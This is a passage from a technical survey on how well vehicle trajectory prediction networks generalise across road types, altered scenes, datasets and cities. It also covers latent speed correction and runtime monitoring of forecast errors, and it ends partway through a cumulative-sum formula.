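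Forecasts can miss this braking even when the training data come from roundabouts. In *Evaluation of Differentially Constrained Motion Models for Graph-Based Trajectory Prediction*, Westny, Oskarsson and colleagues (2023) combined one neural network with nine motion models, which convert the network's output into positions. In the simplest, the network outputs a velocity. In others, it outputs an acceleration or a steering angle, and equations of motion are used to calculate the positions. They trained and tested each combination separately on highD and on rounD, so the results measure how difficult each road type is rather than how well a predictor transfers. The forecasts extended five seconds ahead.

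| Predictor | highD, ADE | rounD, ADE | highD, FDE | rounD, FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.49 m | 6.49 m | 4.01 m | 17.1 m |
| Constant acceleration | 0.78 m | 4.83 m | 2.63 m | 16.2 m |
| Nine learned predictors | 0.25–0.33 m | 0.98–1.48 m | 0.85–1.05 m | 3.03–4.81 m |

The choice of motion model changed the average error by only 8 cm on the motorway dataset, highD, but by up to 50 cm at roundabouts, where models based on a vehicle's heading and speed did worse than simpler ones. The lowest error at roundabouts was about four times the lowest on highD. The learned predictors missed between 34% and 74% of final positions at roundabouts, compared with 5% to 7% on highD.

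In one roundabout example from Westny and colleagues, the forecasts followed roughly the right path, but most overshot the car's true position. Only a few predicted that the driver would slow down before the curve. Most stayed accurate for up to three seconds and then diverged. Timing errors also appear in the averages. For the simplest motion model, the average error at roundabouts fell from 0.99 m to 0.60 m when the researchers measured the distance to the nearest recorded point on the true path, regardless of when the car was there.

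A test of how well a motorway-trained predictor transfers to roundabouts needs to compare it with a roundabout-trained predictor on the same vehicles. If the motorway-trained predictor's error were four times as high at roundabouts as on motorways, that alone would not show poor transfer, because roundabout-trained predictors have errors that high too.

### Direct tests from highway to town

Of these studies, only the VectorNet one tested highway-trained predictors on urban roads. Miss rates were 75% at roundabouts and 77% at intersections, compared with around 50% for predictors trained at one urban site and tested at another. This is the clearest sign that road type matters. But both expressway sites were in China and all the urban sites were in the United States or Germany, so each highway-to-urban test changed the country as well as the road type. The expressway recordings also contained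 no pedestrians or cyclists, and their map had roughly half as many lines as the urban maps.

Quintanar and colleagues had German recordings of all three road types, but outside highD they tested the highD-trained version only on merging highway traffic. Its ADE there was 2.45 m, compared with 1.19 m on highD. They could have tested it on inD and rounD, which would have kept the country the same. A full test would also include a highway that was not in the training data, to separate the effect of a new road type from the effect of an unfamiliar site.

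## Altered scenes that expose what a model relies on

Moving a predictor from one recorded site to another changes the road, the drivers and sometimes the country at once. Researchers can isolate a single influence by altering only one thing in a recorded scene. They choose a change for which they already know how a sound forecast should respond, then compare the forecasts before and after. For example, if they make the road ahead bend left, the forecast should bend left too, but if they remove a parked car from a distant side street, the forecast should stay the same. Methods that divide a forecast's accuracy among its inputs show how much each input matters, but an altered scene also shows whether the model responds correctly when that input changes.

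### Bending a recorded road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, bent the roads in scenes from Argoverse. They rotated each scene so that the vehicle faced along the x-axis, then shifted the map sideways:

$$(x,\,y)\;\rightarrow\;\big(x,\;y+f(x-b)\big)$$

The function $f$ is zero for negative inputs and $b$ is 5 m, so the road behind the vehicle and the first 5 m ahead are unchanged. Bahari and colleagues used three shapes for $f$: a single turn, two turns in opposite directions, and a wave, which they call a ripple road. One of their single turns follows $f(u)=0.002u^3$ for the first 10 m, then runs straight at the angle it has reached, about 31° from the road's original direction.

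A bend that no car could take at its recorded speed would make the test unfair. The researchers therefore calculated the highest speed at which tyre friction can hold a car on the curve:

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\mu g R}$$

Here $R$ is the radius of the tightest part of the bend, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, which they set at 0.7. If the vehicle's recorded speed was above the limit, they slowed down its past track. In the example, the tightest radius is about 12.7 m, so the limit is 9.3 m/s. A car recorded at 14 m/s would enter the altered scene at 9.3 m/s. A three-second forecast that continued straight ahead would end 28 m away, where the lane has moved almost 10 m to the side.

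### How often the forecasts left the road

Bahari and colleagues tested three neural networks. LaneGCN represents the map as a graph of connected lane segments. WIMP uses an attention mechanism to pick out relevant parts of the map. DATF's training includes a term that encourages forecasts to stay on the road. For comparison, they tested a rule that follows the centre of the lane within the limits of a car's steering and acceleration. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which at least one forecast point lay off the road.

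| Predictor | Original road | Single turn | Double turn | Ripple road | Worst of all three | Worst, trivial scenes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 82 | 99 |
| WIMP | 1 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 63 | 82 |
| LaneGCN | 1 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 66 | 81 |
| Lane-following rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column leaves out scenes where failure is almost impossible, such as those with a stationary vehicle. The few failures on the original roads came mostly from map errors. A researcher who looked only at the original scenes would have concluded that all three networks could follow a road.

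For each scene, Bahari and colleagues made 60 attempts at altering the road and kept the version that put the most forecast points off the road. LaneGCN's 66% failure rate therefore shows that most scenes have some drivable version that defeats it, not that it fails on 66% of bends. Bends that defeat one network can also defeat another. LaneGCN's forecasts left the road in 44% of the bends that had defeated DATF.

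Sharper turns caused more failures, and left turns caused more failures than right turns. The researchers suggest this may reflect an imbalance in the training data.

### Whether the bent roads are realistic

One objection is that a network can't be blamed for failing on roads that don't exist. Hagenus and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of tests on altered data, since a gap may remain between simulated and real behaviour. Bahari and colleagues have two replies. The first is that the lane-following rule stayed on the road in practically every altered scene, so a car could physically have driven there. For vehicles that had been travelling too fast for the bend, the speed limit reduced the share of scenes in which the rule left the road from 3% to 1%.

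Their second reply is that similar roads exist. They took 20,000 map squares, each 200 m wide, from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. LaneGCN's map-reading component summarised each square as 128 numbers, and a search found the ten real squares most similar to a given altered scene. They then ran LaneGCN on these real layouts. It forecast paths off the road in examples from all four places, including one on South Street in New York, though it succeeded in other examples.

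These locations show that such road shapes exist in the real world. But they are selected examples that only partly resemble the altered scenes, and Bahari and colleagues don't report how often LaneGCN failed on them. The squares came from OpenStreetMap, a public map without recorded traffic, so the forecasts couldn't be compared with real drivers' paths.

The vehicle's approach to the bend is harder to justify as realistic than the bend's shape. A friction coefficient of 0.7 allows a sideways acceleration of 6.9 m/s², far more than most drivers would choose. Drivers also usually brake before a sharp bend, but slowing down the whole past track adds no braking. On a real road, a predictor might therefore have braking as an early sign of the bend, which the altered scene lacks. The test is best read as a check on whether a network can use the map when the vehicle's past motion doesn't indicate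 a bend ahead.

### Past motion and unfamiliar roads

In one altered scene, LaneGCN's forecast continued the vehicle's past track instead of following the bend. Bahari and colleagues hypothesize that the networks, like the expressway-trained version of VectorNet, relied on past motion because it was usually enough for prediction in their training data.

In *Stay on Track*, Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023) reran the test and tried to separate the possible causes. They noticed that LaneGCN's forecasts hardly changed when the road did, so they trained one version with the vehicle's past motion hidden in half of the training samples and another with no past motion at all. The table gives the off-road probability, the total probability that a predictor assigns to paths that leave the road, in per cent. The last row shows a formula that ignores the map and tries six fixed accelerations.

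| Predictor | Original road | Single turn | Double turn | Ripple road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0.7 | 38.2 | 63.9 | 61.2 |
| LaneGCN, past hidden in half of training | 0.7 | 45.7 | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| LaneGCN, no past motion | 1.0 | 54.7 | 68.6 | 67.8 |
| LaneGCN, lane-based coordinates | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Constant acceleration | 14.5 | 58.2 | 57.6 | 61.9 |

On double turns and ripple roads, LaneGCN's predictions left the road about as often as those of the formula without a map, which fits the idea that it was extending past motion. But reliance on past motion can't be the whole explanation, because removing that input made the predictions worse. They still kept to the original roads, so LaneGCN must have been using the map there, but this did not carry over to the bent roads. The network had apparently also learned to interpret only the kinds of road that were common in its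 training data.

The fourth row shows the remedy that Hallgarten and colleagues propose. They describe each position by how far along a lane it is and how far to the side. In these coordinates, a car that follows a bend moves in a straight line, so a network that extends the car's past motion will predict a path that follows the road. But the change makes predictions less accurate on ordinary roads, where LaneGCN's minADE rose from 0.65 m to 0.74 m.

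A forecast that stays on the road can still be inaccurate. On single turns, the lane-based version's most likely forecast ended more than 2 m from the expected position in 86% of scenes, compared with 54% on the original roads. The expected position is uncertain because Hallgarten and colleagues had to construct it by bending the recorded path along with the road.

### What further training repaired

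Bahari and colleagues also fine-tuned LaneGCN (continued its training) on a mixture of original and bent roads. The share of scenes with an off-road forecast fell from 66% to 46% on the sharpest bends and from 35% to 21% on bends a third as sharp. The share of forecast points off the road fell from 23% to 14% on the sharpest bends. Accuracy on the original roads was unchanged, with an ADE of 1.35 m before and after. Hagenus and colleagues report that training on altered scenes more often reduces accuracy on ordinary ones.

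The repair was partial, and the researchers measured it only on the three types of bend used in the extra training, so it doesn't show whether the network would cope better with other unfamiliar layouts. For example, when they added merging lanes to the test, 14% of scenes produced off-road forecasts, but they don't report a result for the fine-tuned network.

Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, tried a remedy that doesn't require training on bent roads. Standard training corrects only the best of a predictor's six forecasts, so the other five can leave the road without penalty. They added a penalty for every forecast that leaves the road, and it increases with the forecast's distance from the road. They tested this on two transformer networks, Wayformer and AutoBots, and scored each by summing how far its forecasts strayed from the drivable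 area over time.

On Argoverse 2, bending the roads raised this score from 0.30 to 1.19 for AutoBots and from 0.68 to 4.16 for Wayformer, although Wayformer had the lower minADE on the original scenes. The penalty reduced Wayformer's score on bent roads from 4.16 to 1.69 on Argoverse 2, but only from 8.89 to 7.41 on nuScenes.

### Deleting road users that don't matter

*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which a good forecast should stay the same, whereas in the bent-road test it has to change. Five people watched each 20-second recording from Waymo's dataset and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in the recording vehicle's place. The researchers told them to mark any doubtful cases, and treated a road user as irrelevant only if none of the five had marked it. Even with this caution, only 13% of road users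 counted as relevant.

Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the irrelevant road users and forecast the recording vehicle's path again. The average error hardly changed, but this was misleading. If the error rises by 0.5 m in one scene and falls by 0.5 m in another, the average stays the same although both forecasts have changed. They therefore averaged the size of the change in each scene, regardless of its direction:

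$$\text{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,\text{minADE}_i^{\text{deleted}}-\text{minADE}_i^{\text{original}}\,\big|$$

| Predictor | minADE, original | minADE, after deletion | Average change per scene | Change relative to original error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m | 37.5% |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m | 26.8% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m | 25.7% |

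For MultiPath++, the error fell in 43% of scenes. Most changes were below 0.1 m, but some exceeded 1 m and a few reached 8 m. In one scene, the deletion caused a predictor to miss the right turn the vehicle made. In another, MultiPath++ forecast a right turn in the middle of a straight road.

The number of deleted road users mattered as well as their relevance. Across six versions of the predictors, deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error by an average of 0.131 m, almost as much as deleting all the relevant ones (0.145 m). But there are far more irrelevant road users. When the researchers deleted equal numbers of each, deleting the irrelevant ones changed the error by only 0.051 m. The predictors had therefore learned something about which road users matter.

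A predictor can be unsound even if its forecasts change little when irrelevant road users are removed from a scene. A constant-velocity model's forecasts wouldn't change at all, because it ignores all other road users, but it would fail on a curved road. Wayformer's forecasts changed little whether the removed road users were relevant or irrelevant. Roelofs and colleagues take this to mean that Wayformer is less sensitive to other road users in general.

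### Why irrelevant road users affect forecasts

After other vehicles were deleted from the scenes, some forecasts broke traffic rules even though the map was still available. Some predictors may have been using those vehicles to infer where the road was. For example, a row of parked cars marks the edge of a street, and a network that has learned to rely on the cars can make errors when they are gone.

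The objection about realism also applies here, because deleting most of the traffic can leave a scene emptier than most of the network's training scenes. Roelofs and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the effect, and the much smaller change after fewer deletions supports that explanation. The labels are also imperfect. The researchers expected labellers to mark only the car directly in front in a queue, but braking further ahead can give a driver early warning, so some of the deleted cars may have provided useful information.

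More varied training reduced how much the error changed when scenes were altered. For a version of MultiPath++ trained to forecast all road users, the average change was 37% of the original error when trained on a tenth of the data and 25% when trained on the full dataset. Randomly removing stationary road users during training reduced the change from 0.226 m to 0.183 m and lowered the error on the original scenes from 0.900 m to 0.819 m.

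### Closing part of the road

Researchers have continued to test newer models with altered inputs. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) blanked a driving model's cameras or removed its motion history. *GoIRL* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts of other vehicles by marking part of the drivable area as closed, as if by a barrier. For example, at a junction where a car could go straight or turn left, closing the road ahead should leave only the left turn.

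Pei and colleagues' predictor, GoIRL, uses inverse reinforcement learning. It divides the surroundings into a grid and infers from recorded driving how desirable each cell is to a driver. It then samples routes that tend to pass through desirable cells and turns them into detailed forecasts. Pei and colleagues compared it with DSP, a network that also receives the drivable area but learns to reproduce recorded paths directly. In the published examples, GoIRL's forecasts avoided the closed area, while DSP's continued into it. The two models had almost the same error on ordinary Argoverse scenes, with a minADE of 0.81 m for GoIRL and 0.82 m for DSP.

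Pei and colleagues credit inverse reinforcement learning for the difference. But GoIRL also replaces the map features of undrivable cells with zeros, which may make a closure easier to detect. A comparison with one other network can't separate the two explanations. The paper shows example pictures but gives no failure rate, so its results can't be compared with those for bent roads. The test also assumes that the self-driving vehicle has already detected the barrier and updated its map.

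## From one dataset or city to another

When a company takes its vehicles to a new city, the road layout, driving habits and mix of road users all change together, whereas altered scenes change one thing at a time. Researchers imitate such a move by training a predictor on one public dataset and testing it on another. As in the tests across road types, the fair comparison is with a predictor trained on traffic from the second dataset.

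### Three datasets in one format

A network can fail on a new dataset just because the data is recorded differently. For example, Waymo's dataset gives the size of each vehicle and nuScenes does not, and map points are about 1 m apart in nuScenes but 0.5 m apart in Waymo's data. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) removed such differences by converting nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's dataset to a common format. They kept only features available in all three, spaced the map points 0.5 m apart and measured every position relative to the vehicle being forecast. Each predictor received two seconds of a vehicle's motion and forecast the next six.

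Feng and colleagues trained three transformer networks: AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), Wayformer (16.5 million) and MTR (60.1 million). MTR starts from a set of typical endpoints, called anchors, and refines them into forecasts. The table gives MTR's Brier-minFDE (minFDE plus a penalty when the best forecast was given a low probability), with six forecasts per vehicle.

| MTR trained on | Training tracks | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
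|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

On each dataset, the version trained only on that dataset did better than the versions trained only on another, but the margin varied widely. On Waymo's data, the nuScenes version had more than three times the error of the Waymo version, but on nuScenes the Waymo version was only 8% worse than the nuScenes version. That gap is small partly because the nuScenes version had few tracks to learn from, which makes it a weak baseline. The Waymo version was 37% worse on nuScenes than the version trained on all three datasets, which had an error of 2.27.

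For all three networks, training on Waymo's data transferred best, followed by Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes. The datasets rank in the same order by size, so Feng and colleagues repeated the test with AutoBot, using 30,000 tracks from each dataset, and the order stayed the same. They attribute the rest of Waymo's advantage to variety. It has about twice the share of left and right turns, and fewer vehicles whose motion is easy to extrapolate. A Kalman filter's straight-line forecast ended within 10 m of the true position for about 24% of Waymo's tracks, compared with 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2.

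### Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore

A common format cannot remove every difference in how companies record and label traffic, so Feng and colleagues also compared cities within a single dataset, nuPlan. They trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each city. The table again shows the Brier-minFDE.

| Trained on | Tested on Pittsburgh | Tested on Boston | Tested on Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
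| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The Singapore version had the highest average error, which Feng and colleagues expected because people there drive on the left. But the Boston version did worse in Pittsburgh, another American city, than in Singapore, so the side of the road can't explain its results. Moving from Pittsburgh to Boston was also much easier than moving from Boston to Pittsburgh, so a company can't infer from one successful move that the reverse will work.

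### Argoverse 2 and Waymo with a longer history

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, asked whether a larger training set makes every network transfer better. After converting both datasets to a common format, they had about 200,000 training samples from Argoverse 2 and 472,000 from Waymo. Waymo's training recordings last 9.1 seconds, so each network received five seconds of motion and forecast the next 4.1. Yao and colleagues also removed lane edges from the maps, because Waymo's dataset lacks them at junctions.

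They compared two established networks, QCNet (7.6 million parameters) and Forecast-MAE (1.9 million), with their own much smaller network, EP (345,000). QCNet and Forecast-MAE take in and put out lists of positions, ten for every second. EP describes motion with polynomials instead:

$$\hat{x}(t)=c_0+c_1t+c_2t^2+\dots+c_nt^n$$

A second polynomial gives the other coordinate. The network outputs only the coefficients. For the braking car in the background example, these would be 0, 20 and −1.5, since the car covers $20t-1.5t^2$ metres. A list of positions for the same 4.1 seconds would have 41 entries. A polynomial with few terms is always smooth, so EP can't learn to reproduce the measurement noise of one company's sensors, but it also can't represent very abrupt changes.

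The table gives the minFDE in metres, again with six forecasts. The EP figures are for the version trained, like QCNet, to forecast every road user in a scene.

| Network | Trained and tested on Argoverse 2 | Trained and tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.79 | 0.83 | 1.37 |
| EP | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

Training on Waymo's data instead of Argoverse 2's raised the final error on Argoverse 2 by 73% for QCNet and Forecast-MAE and by 30% for EP. EP's increase was smaller mainly because its error was higher to begin with. After training on Waymo's data, EP had a final error only about 2 cm below QCNet's, although its average error was clearly lower (0.61 m against 0.70 m). Limited computer memory may also have worsened QCNet's results, because it forced Yao and colleagues to restrict how many road users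 and map elements the model received during training on Waymo's data.

EP transferred slightly better from Waymo's larger dataset to Argoverse 2 than in the other direction, when compared with a version trained on the target dataset, but the gap was still large. On Argoverse 2, the ADE of the most likely forecast was 1.46 m for the version trained on Waymo's data, 26% worse than the 1.16 m for the version trained on Argoverse 2. On Waymo's data, the Argoverse version's error was 1.14 m, 39% worse than the Waymo version's 0.82 m. Yao and colleagues were surprised that the larger training set seemed to make transfer worse, because the Waymo version's error rose from one dataset to the other while the Argoverse version's barely changed. Those changes mix the effect of training with the difficulty of the test, since Argoverse 2 was harder for EP whichever data it learned from.

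Waymo's data may have been easier to predict because of the longer history. Waymo selected scenes in which something interesting happens after the first second, so with five seconds of history, much of the braking and turning has already happened when the forecast begins. To check this, Yao and colleagues divided the distance each road user covered in 4.1 seconds by the distance it would have covered at constant speed, which gives 1 for steady motion and 0.69 for the braking car. They did the same for sideways movement, where steady motion gives 0. The results were closer to the steady-motion values when forecasts began after five seconds than after 1.1 seconds.

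Yao and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that networks trained on these scenes might forecast too few changes of speed and direction on Argoverse 2 because they would have seen fewer of them in training. They also suggest that Argoverse's noisier measurements may have contributed.

### Dense traffic in Taiwan

All of these datasets consist mostly of cars that keep to their lanes. *HetroD* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, contains 65,400 tracks filmed by drone at six busy places in Taiwan, and 70% of them belong to pedestrians, cyclists and riders of scooters or motorcycles. Scooters outnumber cars, and their riders weave, squeeze between lanes and negotiate right of way informally.

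Chen and colleagues trained MTR and Wayformer on nuScenes and on 30% of Waymo's training data, then tested them on selected difficult cases from HetroD. The table gives the Brier-minFDE. The last row is for versions trained on HetroD and tested at HetroD locations not in their training data.

| Training data | MTR, home dataset | MTR, HetroD | Wayformer, home dataset | Wayformer, HetroD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
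| nuScenes | 2.95 | 6.76 | 2.99 | 9.37 |
| Waymo | 2.28 | 6.71 | 2.20 | 10.75 |
| HetroD, other locations | – | 1.17 | – | 1.53 |

HetroD isn't especially hard for a network that has learned from similar traffic. MTR's error there was 1.17 after training at other Taiwanese locations and nearly six times as high after training on Waymo's data. (At locations that were in the training data, it was only 0.44.)

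According to Chen and colleagues, the networks trained on Waymo or nuScenes generally forecast too much movement in HetroD. Suppose a scooter approaches a junction at 8 m/s. In orderly traffic with a clear lane ahead, its rider would usually hold that speed and cover 48 m in six seconds. In a junction crowded with other scooters, she might slow to 2 m/s over the first two seconds and stay at that speed, covering only 18 m. A network trained on orderly traffic would place her 30 m too far ahead. This is a concept shift, because her past track may look the same in both places but her next few seconds differ. The same happens when a slow car moves from a motorway queue to a roundabout entrance.

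The evidence for this explanation is limited because Chen and colleagues judged the excess movement by looking at forecasts and did not measure forecast speeds. They could have divided the forecast distance by the true distance for each road user. Comparing the forecasts with the constant-velocity model's would also help, since a network that only extends the present speed would overshoot too. Forecasts that went farther than the constant-velocity model's would suggest that the network had learned to predict higher speeds from faster traffic.

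The breakdown of errors does fit the explanation. The Waymo-trained MTR had an error of 8.69 for two-wheelers, 3.64 for cars and other vehicles, and 2.85 for pedestrians. Its error was 60% higher in scenes with a dense, varied mix of road users (8.04) than in scenes with a sparse or uniform mix (5.01). For the version trained on HetroD, the difference was only 18%.

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the camera's viewpoint. A drone records every road user continuously, whereas a car's sensors often lose sight of them, which leaves broken tracks. MTR did better on HetroD after training on SinD, a Chinese drone dataset (3.30), than after training on Waymo's data (6.71). But SinD resembles HetroD in traffic as well as viewpoint, since 62% of its road users are pedestrians or on two wheels. The researchers also gave MTR anchors from the test dataset, so that it no longer started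 from endpoints typical of faster roads. The gap remained large, so the anchors were not its only cause.

Simple forecasts also did worse in this traffic. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that assumes constant velocity for everyone else, caused a collision in 0.6% of simulated nuPlan scenes and 4.0% of HetroD scenes. More than half of the HetroD collisions were sideways contacts with pedestrians or two-wheelers. The other road users repeated their recorded motion without reacting to the car, so real riders might have avoided some of these collisions.

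### How far more data helps

Feng and colleagues conclude that the field needs larger and more varied datasets. Their results partly support this. AutoBot's average error fell steadily as they increased its training data from 20% to 100% of the combined datasets. For MTR, combining the datasets reduced the error by 21% on nuScenes and 4% on Argoverse 2, but did not reduce it on Waymo's data. However, the combined data always included recordings from the test dataset, so the gains don't show that a network trained on enough data can predict motion well in a place absent from that data.

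AutoBot's results with different amounts of data are more informative on that point:

| AutoBot trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 tracks from the test dataset | 3.38 | 2.90 |
| 30,000 tracks from Waymo | 4.42 | 4.04 |
| 1,800,000 tracks from Waymo | 3.73 | 3.23 |

Training on sixty times as much Waymo data reduced the error on both datasets, but training on 30,000 local tracks still gave lower error than training on 1.8 million from elsewhere. On HetroD, the larger source dataset gave no advantage. MTR's error was almost the same after training on 30% of Waymo's data as after training on nuScenes, which contains far less data, and Wayformer's error was higher after training on Waymo.

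More data also did little for the hardest cases. On nuScenes, combining the datasets reduced MTR's error from 4.52 to 2.97 where the Kalman filter's forecast was off by 30 to 50 m, but only from 4.25 to 4.20 where it was off by 50 to 100 m. The vehicles in this last group changed their motion most, so they matter most in judging whether a network can forecast change.

Larger or newer networks haven't closed the gap either. After training on Waymo's data, MTR did better than the much smaller AutoBot on nuScenes but worse on Argoverse 2. *RetroMotion* (2025) describes a newer network, with 24 million parameters, that forecasts each road user separately and then revises the forecasts for pairs. Trained on Waymo's data, it had a Brier-minFDE of 3.51 on Argoverse 2, between AutoBot's 3.23 and MTR's 3.63. It missed fewer final positions than either (31%, against 40% and 44%). MTR trained on Argoverse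 2 itself had a Brier-minFDE of 2.08.

Training data cannot contain every situation, so it matters whether a network can combine conditions it has seen separately. In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) tested this within Waymo's dataset. They described each road user's situation in two parts. One covers its own motion and surroundings, such as its speed, lane and the nearest stop sign. The other covers nearby traffic, including how fast others are closing in. An algorithm sorted each part into 11 groups of similar cases, using only the motion before the forecast.

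Stoler and colleagues then kept some combinations out of the training data. In the easier test, the network had seen both halves of each combination, but never together. For example, it might have seen cars approaching a stop sign and cars with a cyclist crossing ahead, but no car in both situations at once. In the harder test, at least one half was new to the network. They used a small version of MTR and averaged the rise in three measures of error.

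Unseen combinations of familiar conditions raised the error by 5.0%, and new conditions raised it by 14.7%. The researchers deliberately held out difficult cases, and their adjustment for this may be imperfect. The difference between the two increases is more reliable, because both held-out sets were about equally difficult as measured by the Kalman filter. It suggests that training data should contain each condition in some form but need not contain every combination. Both increases are much smaller than those between datasets, possibly because the test used a single dataset, with the same sensors and cities.

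As a remedy, Stoler and colleagues added a set of small networks that the model mixes in different proportions depending on the situation, and trained the model to estimate how wrong a Kalman filter would be. They report that this reduced the gaps to 2.8% and 11.5%, but both figures compare the improved model's errors on unseen cases with the original model's errors on familiar ones. The remedy improved forecasts generally more than it improved transfer. In the easier test, the improved model's FDE was 4.41 m for familiar combinations and 4.84 m for new ones, a rise of 10%, compared with 8% for the original model.

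### Changing speed inside the network

If a network's main error in a new place is predicting speeds that are too high, engineers may be able to correct them without retraining the network. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) presents a way to do this, and *Interpretable Representation Learning for Motion Forecasting* (Wagner, 2026) describes it in more detail.

A transformer turns each moment of a vehicle's past motion into a hidden state, a list of numbers that later parts of the network use to make the forecast. In Wagner's network, RedMotion, each hidden state has 128 numbers. No single number represents speed, but the hidden states of fast and slow vehicles may still differ consistently. To check this, Taş and Wagner trained a simple classifier to predict a road user's speed category from a weighted sum of these numbers. After training on Waymo's data, it was right about 95% of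 the time.

They then looked for the direction in which the hidden states change as speed increases. They paired road users travelling above 50 km/h with others below 25 km/h and subtracted the slow one's hidden state from the fast one's. If $D$ is the table of all these differences, the direction is

$$\mathbf{v}=\underset{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\;\mathbf{u}^{\top}\,\text{cov}(D)\,\mathbf{u}$$

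This is the direction of length 1 along which the differences vary most. To change a forecast, they add a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$ to the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ of every past moment and let the rest of the network run as usual:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\tau\,\mathbf{v}$$

A negative $\tau$ makes the predicted motion slower and a positive one makes it faster. If hidden states had only two numbers and the direction were (0.8, 0.6), a $\tau$ of −5 would change the state (6, 5) to (2, 2).

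Taş and Wagner refined the speed direction with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state so that most of its numbers are close to zero. This tends to separate features such as speed and direction of travel. They computed the speed direction in the rewritten form and converted it back to 128 numbers. With this refined direction, $\tau$ corresponds roughly to the percentage change in predicted speed of travel, so a value of −50 cuts that speed by about half. While the vehicle drives, the correction is a single addition and doesn't need the autoencoder.

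To test the method, Wagner simulated slower traffic by stretching the first four seconds of each recorded eight-second future in Waymo's data over the full eight seconds, which halves the speed. The network had trained on normal traffic. The table shows its errors for the best of its forecasts.

| Correction | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 m | 4.62 m | 58% |
| $\tau$ = −30 | 1.69 m | 2.87 m | 22% |
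| $\tau$ = −50 | 1.17 m | 1.80 m | 24% |
| $\tau$ = −70 | 1.81 m | 2.04 m | 30% |

The right correction reduced the average error by 64%, and even corrections that were too weak or too strong nearly halved it. An engineer would therefore need only a rough estimate of how much slower the new traffic is.

The simulated traffic is artificial in a way that favours the method. Every road user slows by the same proportion, and only in the future part of the recording, so a car that has been travelling at 20 m/s suddenly drops to 10 m/s. In a slower city, its past speed would be lower too, and the network could account for that without correction. Wagner also compares the corrected network only with the uncorrected one. Moving each road user at half speed along the path forecast by the uncorrected network might work just as well in this test. A change inside the network could be better in real traffic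 because later parts of the network can still adapt the path. In one of Wagner's examples, a vehicle made to go faster also took a different route that fitted the lanes.

The method depends on how clearly the network separates speeds. For a version of RedMotion trained on Argoverse 2, the classifier was right only 75% of the time, and without the autoencoder's refinement, the speed direction could slow forecasts by at most 3%. Large corrections can also produce impossible motion. At a $\tau$ of −200, pedestrians' forecast paths were more winding than a U-turn. Wagner recommends checking corrected forecasts for winding paths and sudden changes in acceleration before using them.

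Nobody has reported testing this correction on HetroD, where a single value of $\tau$ would probably not suit both the scooters and the cars. The correction would also leave other errors, such as a wrong forecast of who gives way. Wagner knew that −50 was the right value because he had halved the speeds himself, but a vehicle in an unfamiliar city would have to work out the value from its own recent errors, for instance by comparing how far road users travelled with how far it had predicted they would travel.

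## Detecting failure while the vehicle drives

A vehicle can measure its forecasting errors by storing each forecast and comparing it with what its sensors later record. A runtime monitor uses these errors, or other signs of trouble, to decide when the forecasts have become unreliable. But errors also rise and fall in ordinary traffic, so the monitor has to distinguish a difficult but familiar junction from a road where the predictor no longer works.

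### Errors that switch between hidden modes

*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) examines the errors of two neural networks, GRIP++ and FQA, on highway traffic from NGSIM and city traffic from nuScenes and ApolloScape, a Chinese dataset. The errors fell into two overlapping groups, one low and one high. The high group contained 6% of GRIP++'s errors on NGSIM, 23% on ApolloScape and 33% on nuScenes. For FQA, it contained 19%, 42% and 40%, respectively.

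On the highways, errors mostly stayed in the low mode and rose occasionally when vehicles changed lanes or merged. In the cities, the errors switched modes often. The usual descriptions of a traffic scene don't reveal these switches. In one recorded sequence, where a straight lane led into a left turn, the number of road users and their average and maximum speeds barely changed each time the errors switched modes, so a monitor that tracked only speed and traffic density would have missed the switches.

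### The cumulative-sum test

Guo and Su's monitor builds on the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which comes from industrial quality control. The test keeps a running score of the evidence that errors have changed:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\right),\qquad S_0=0$$

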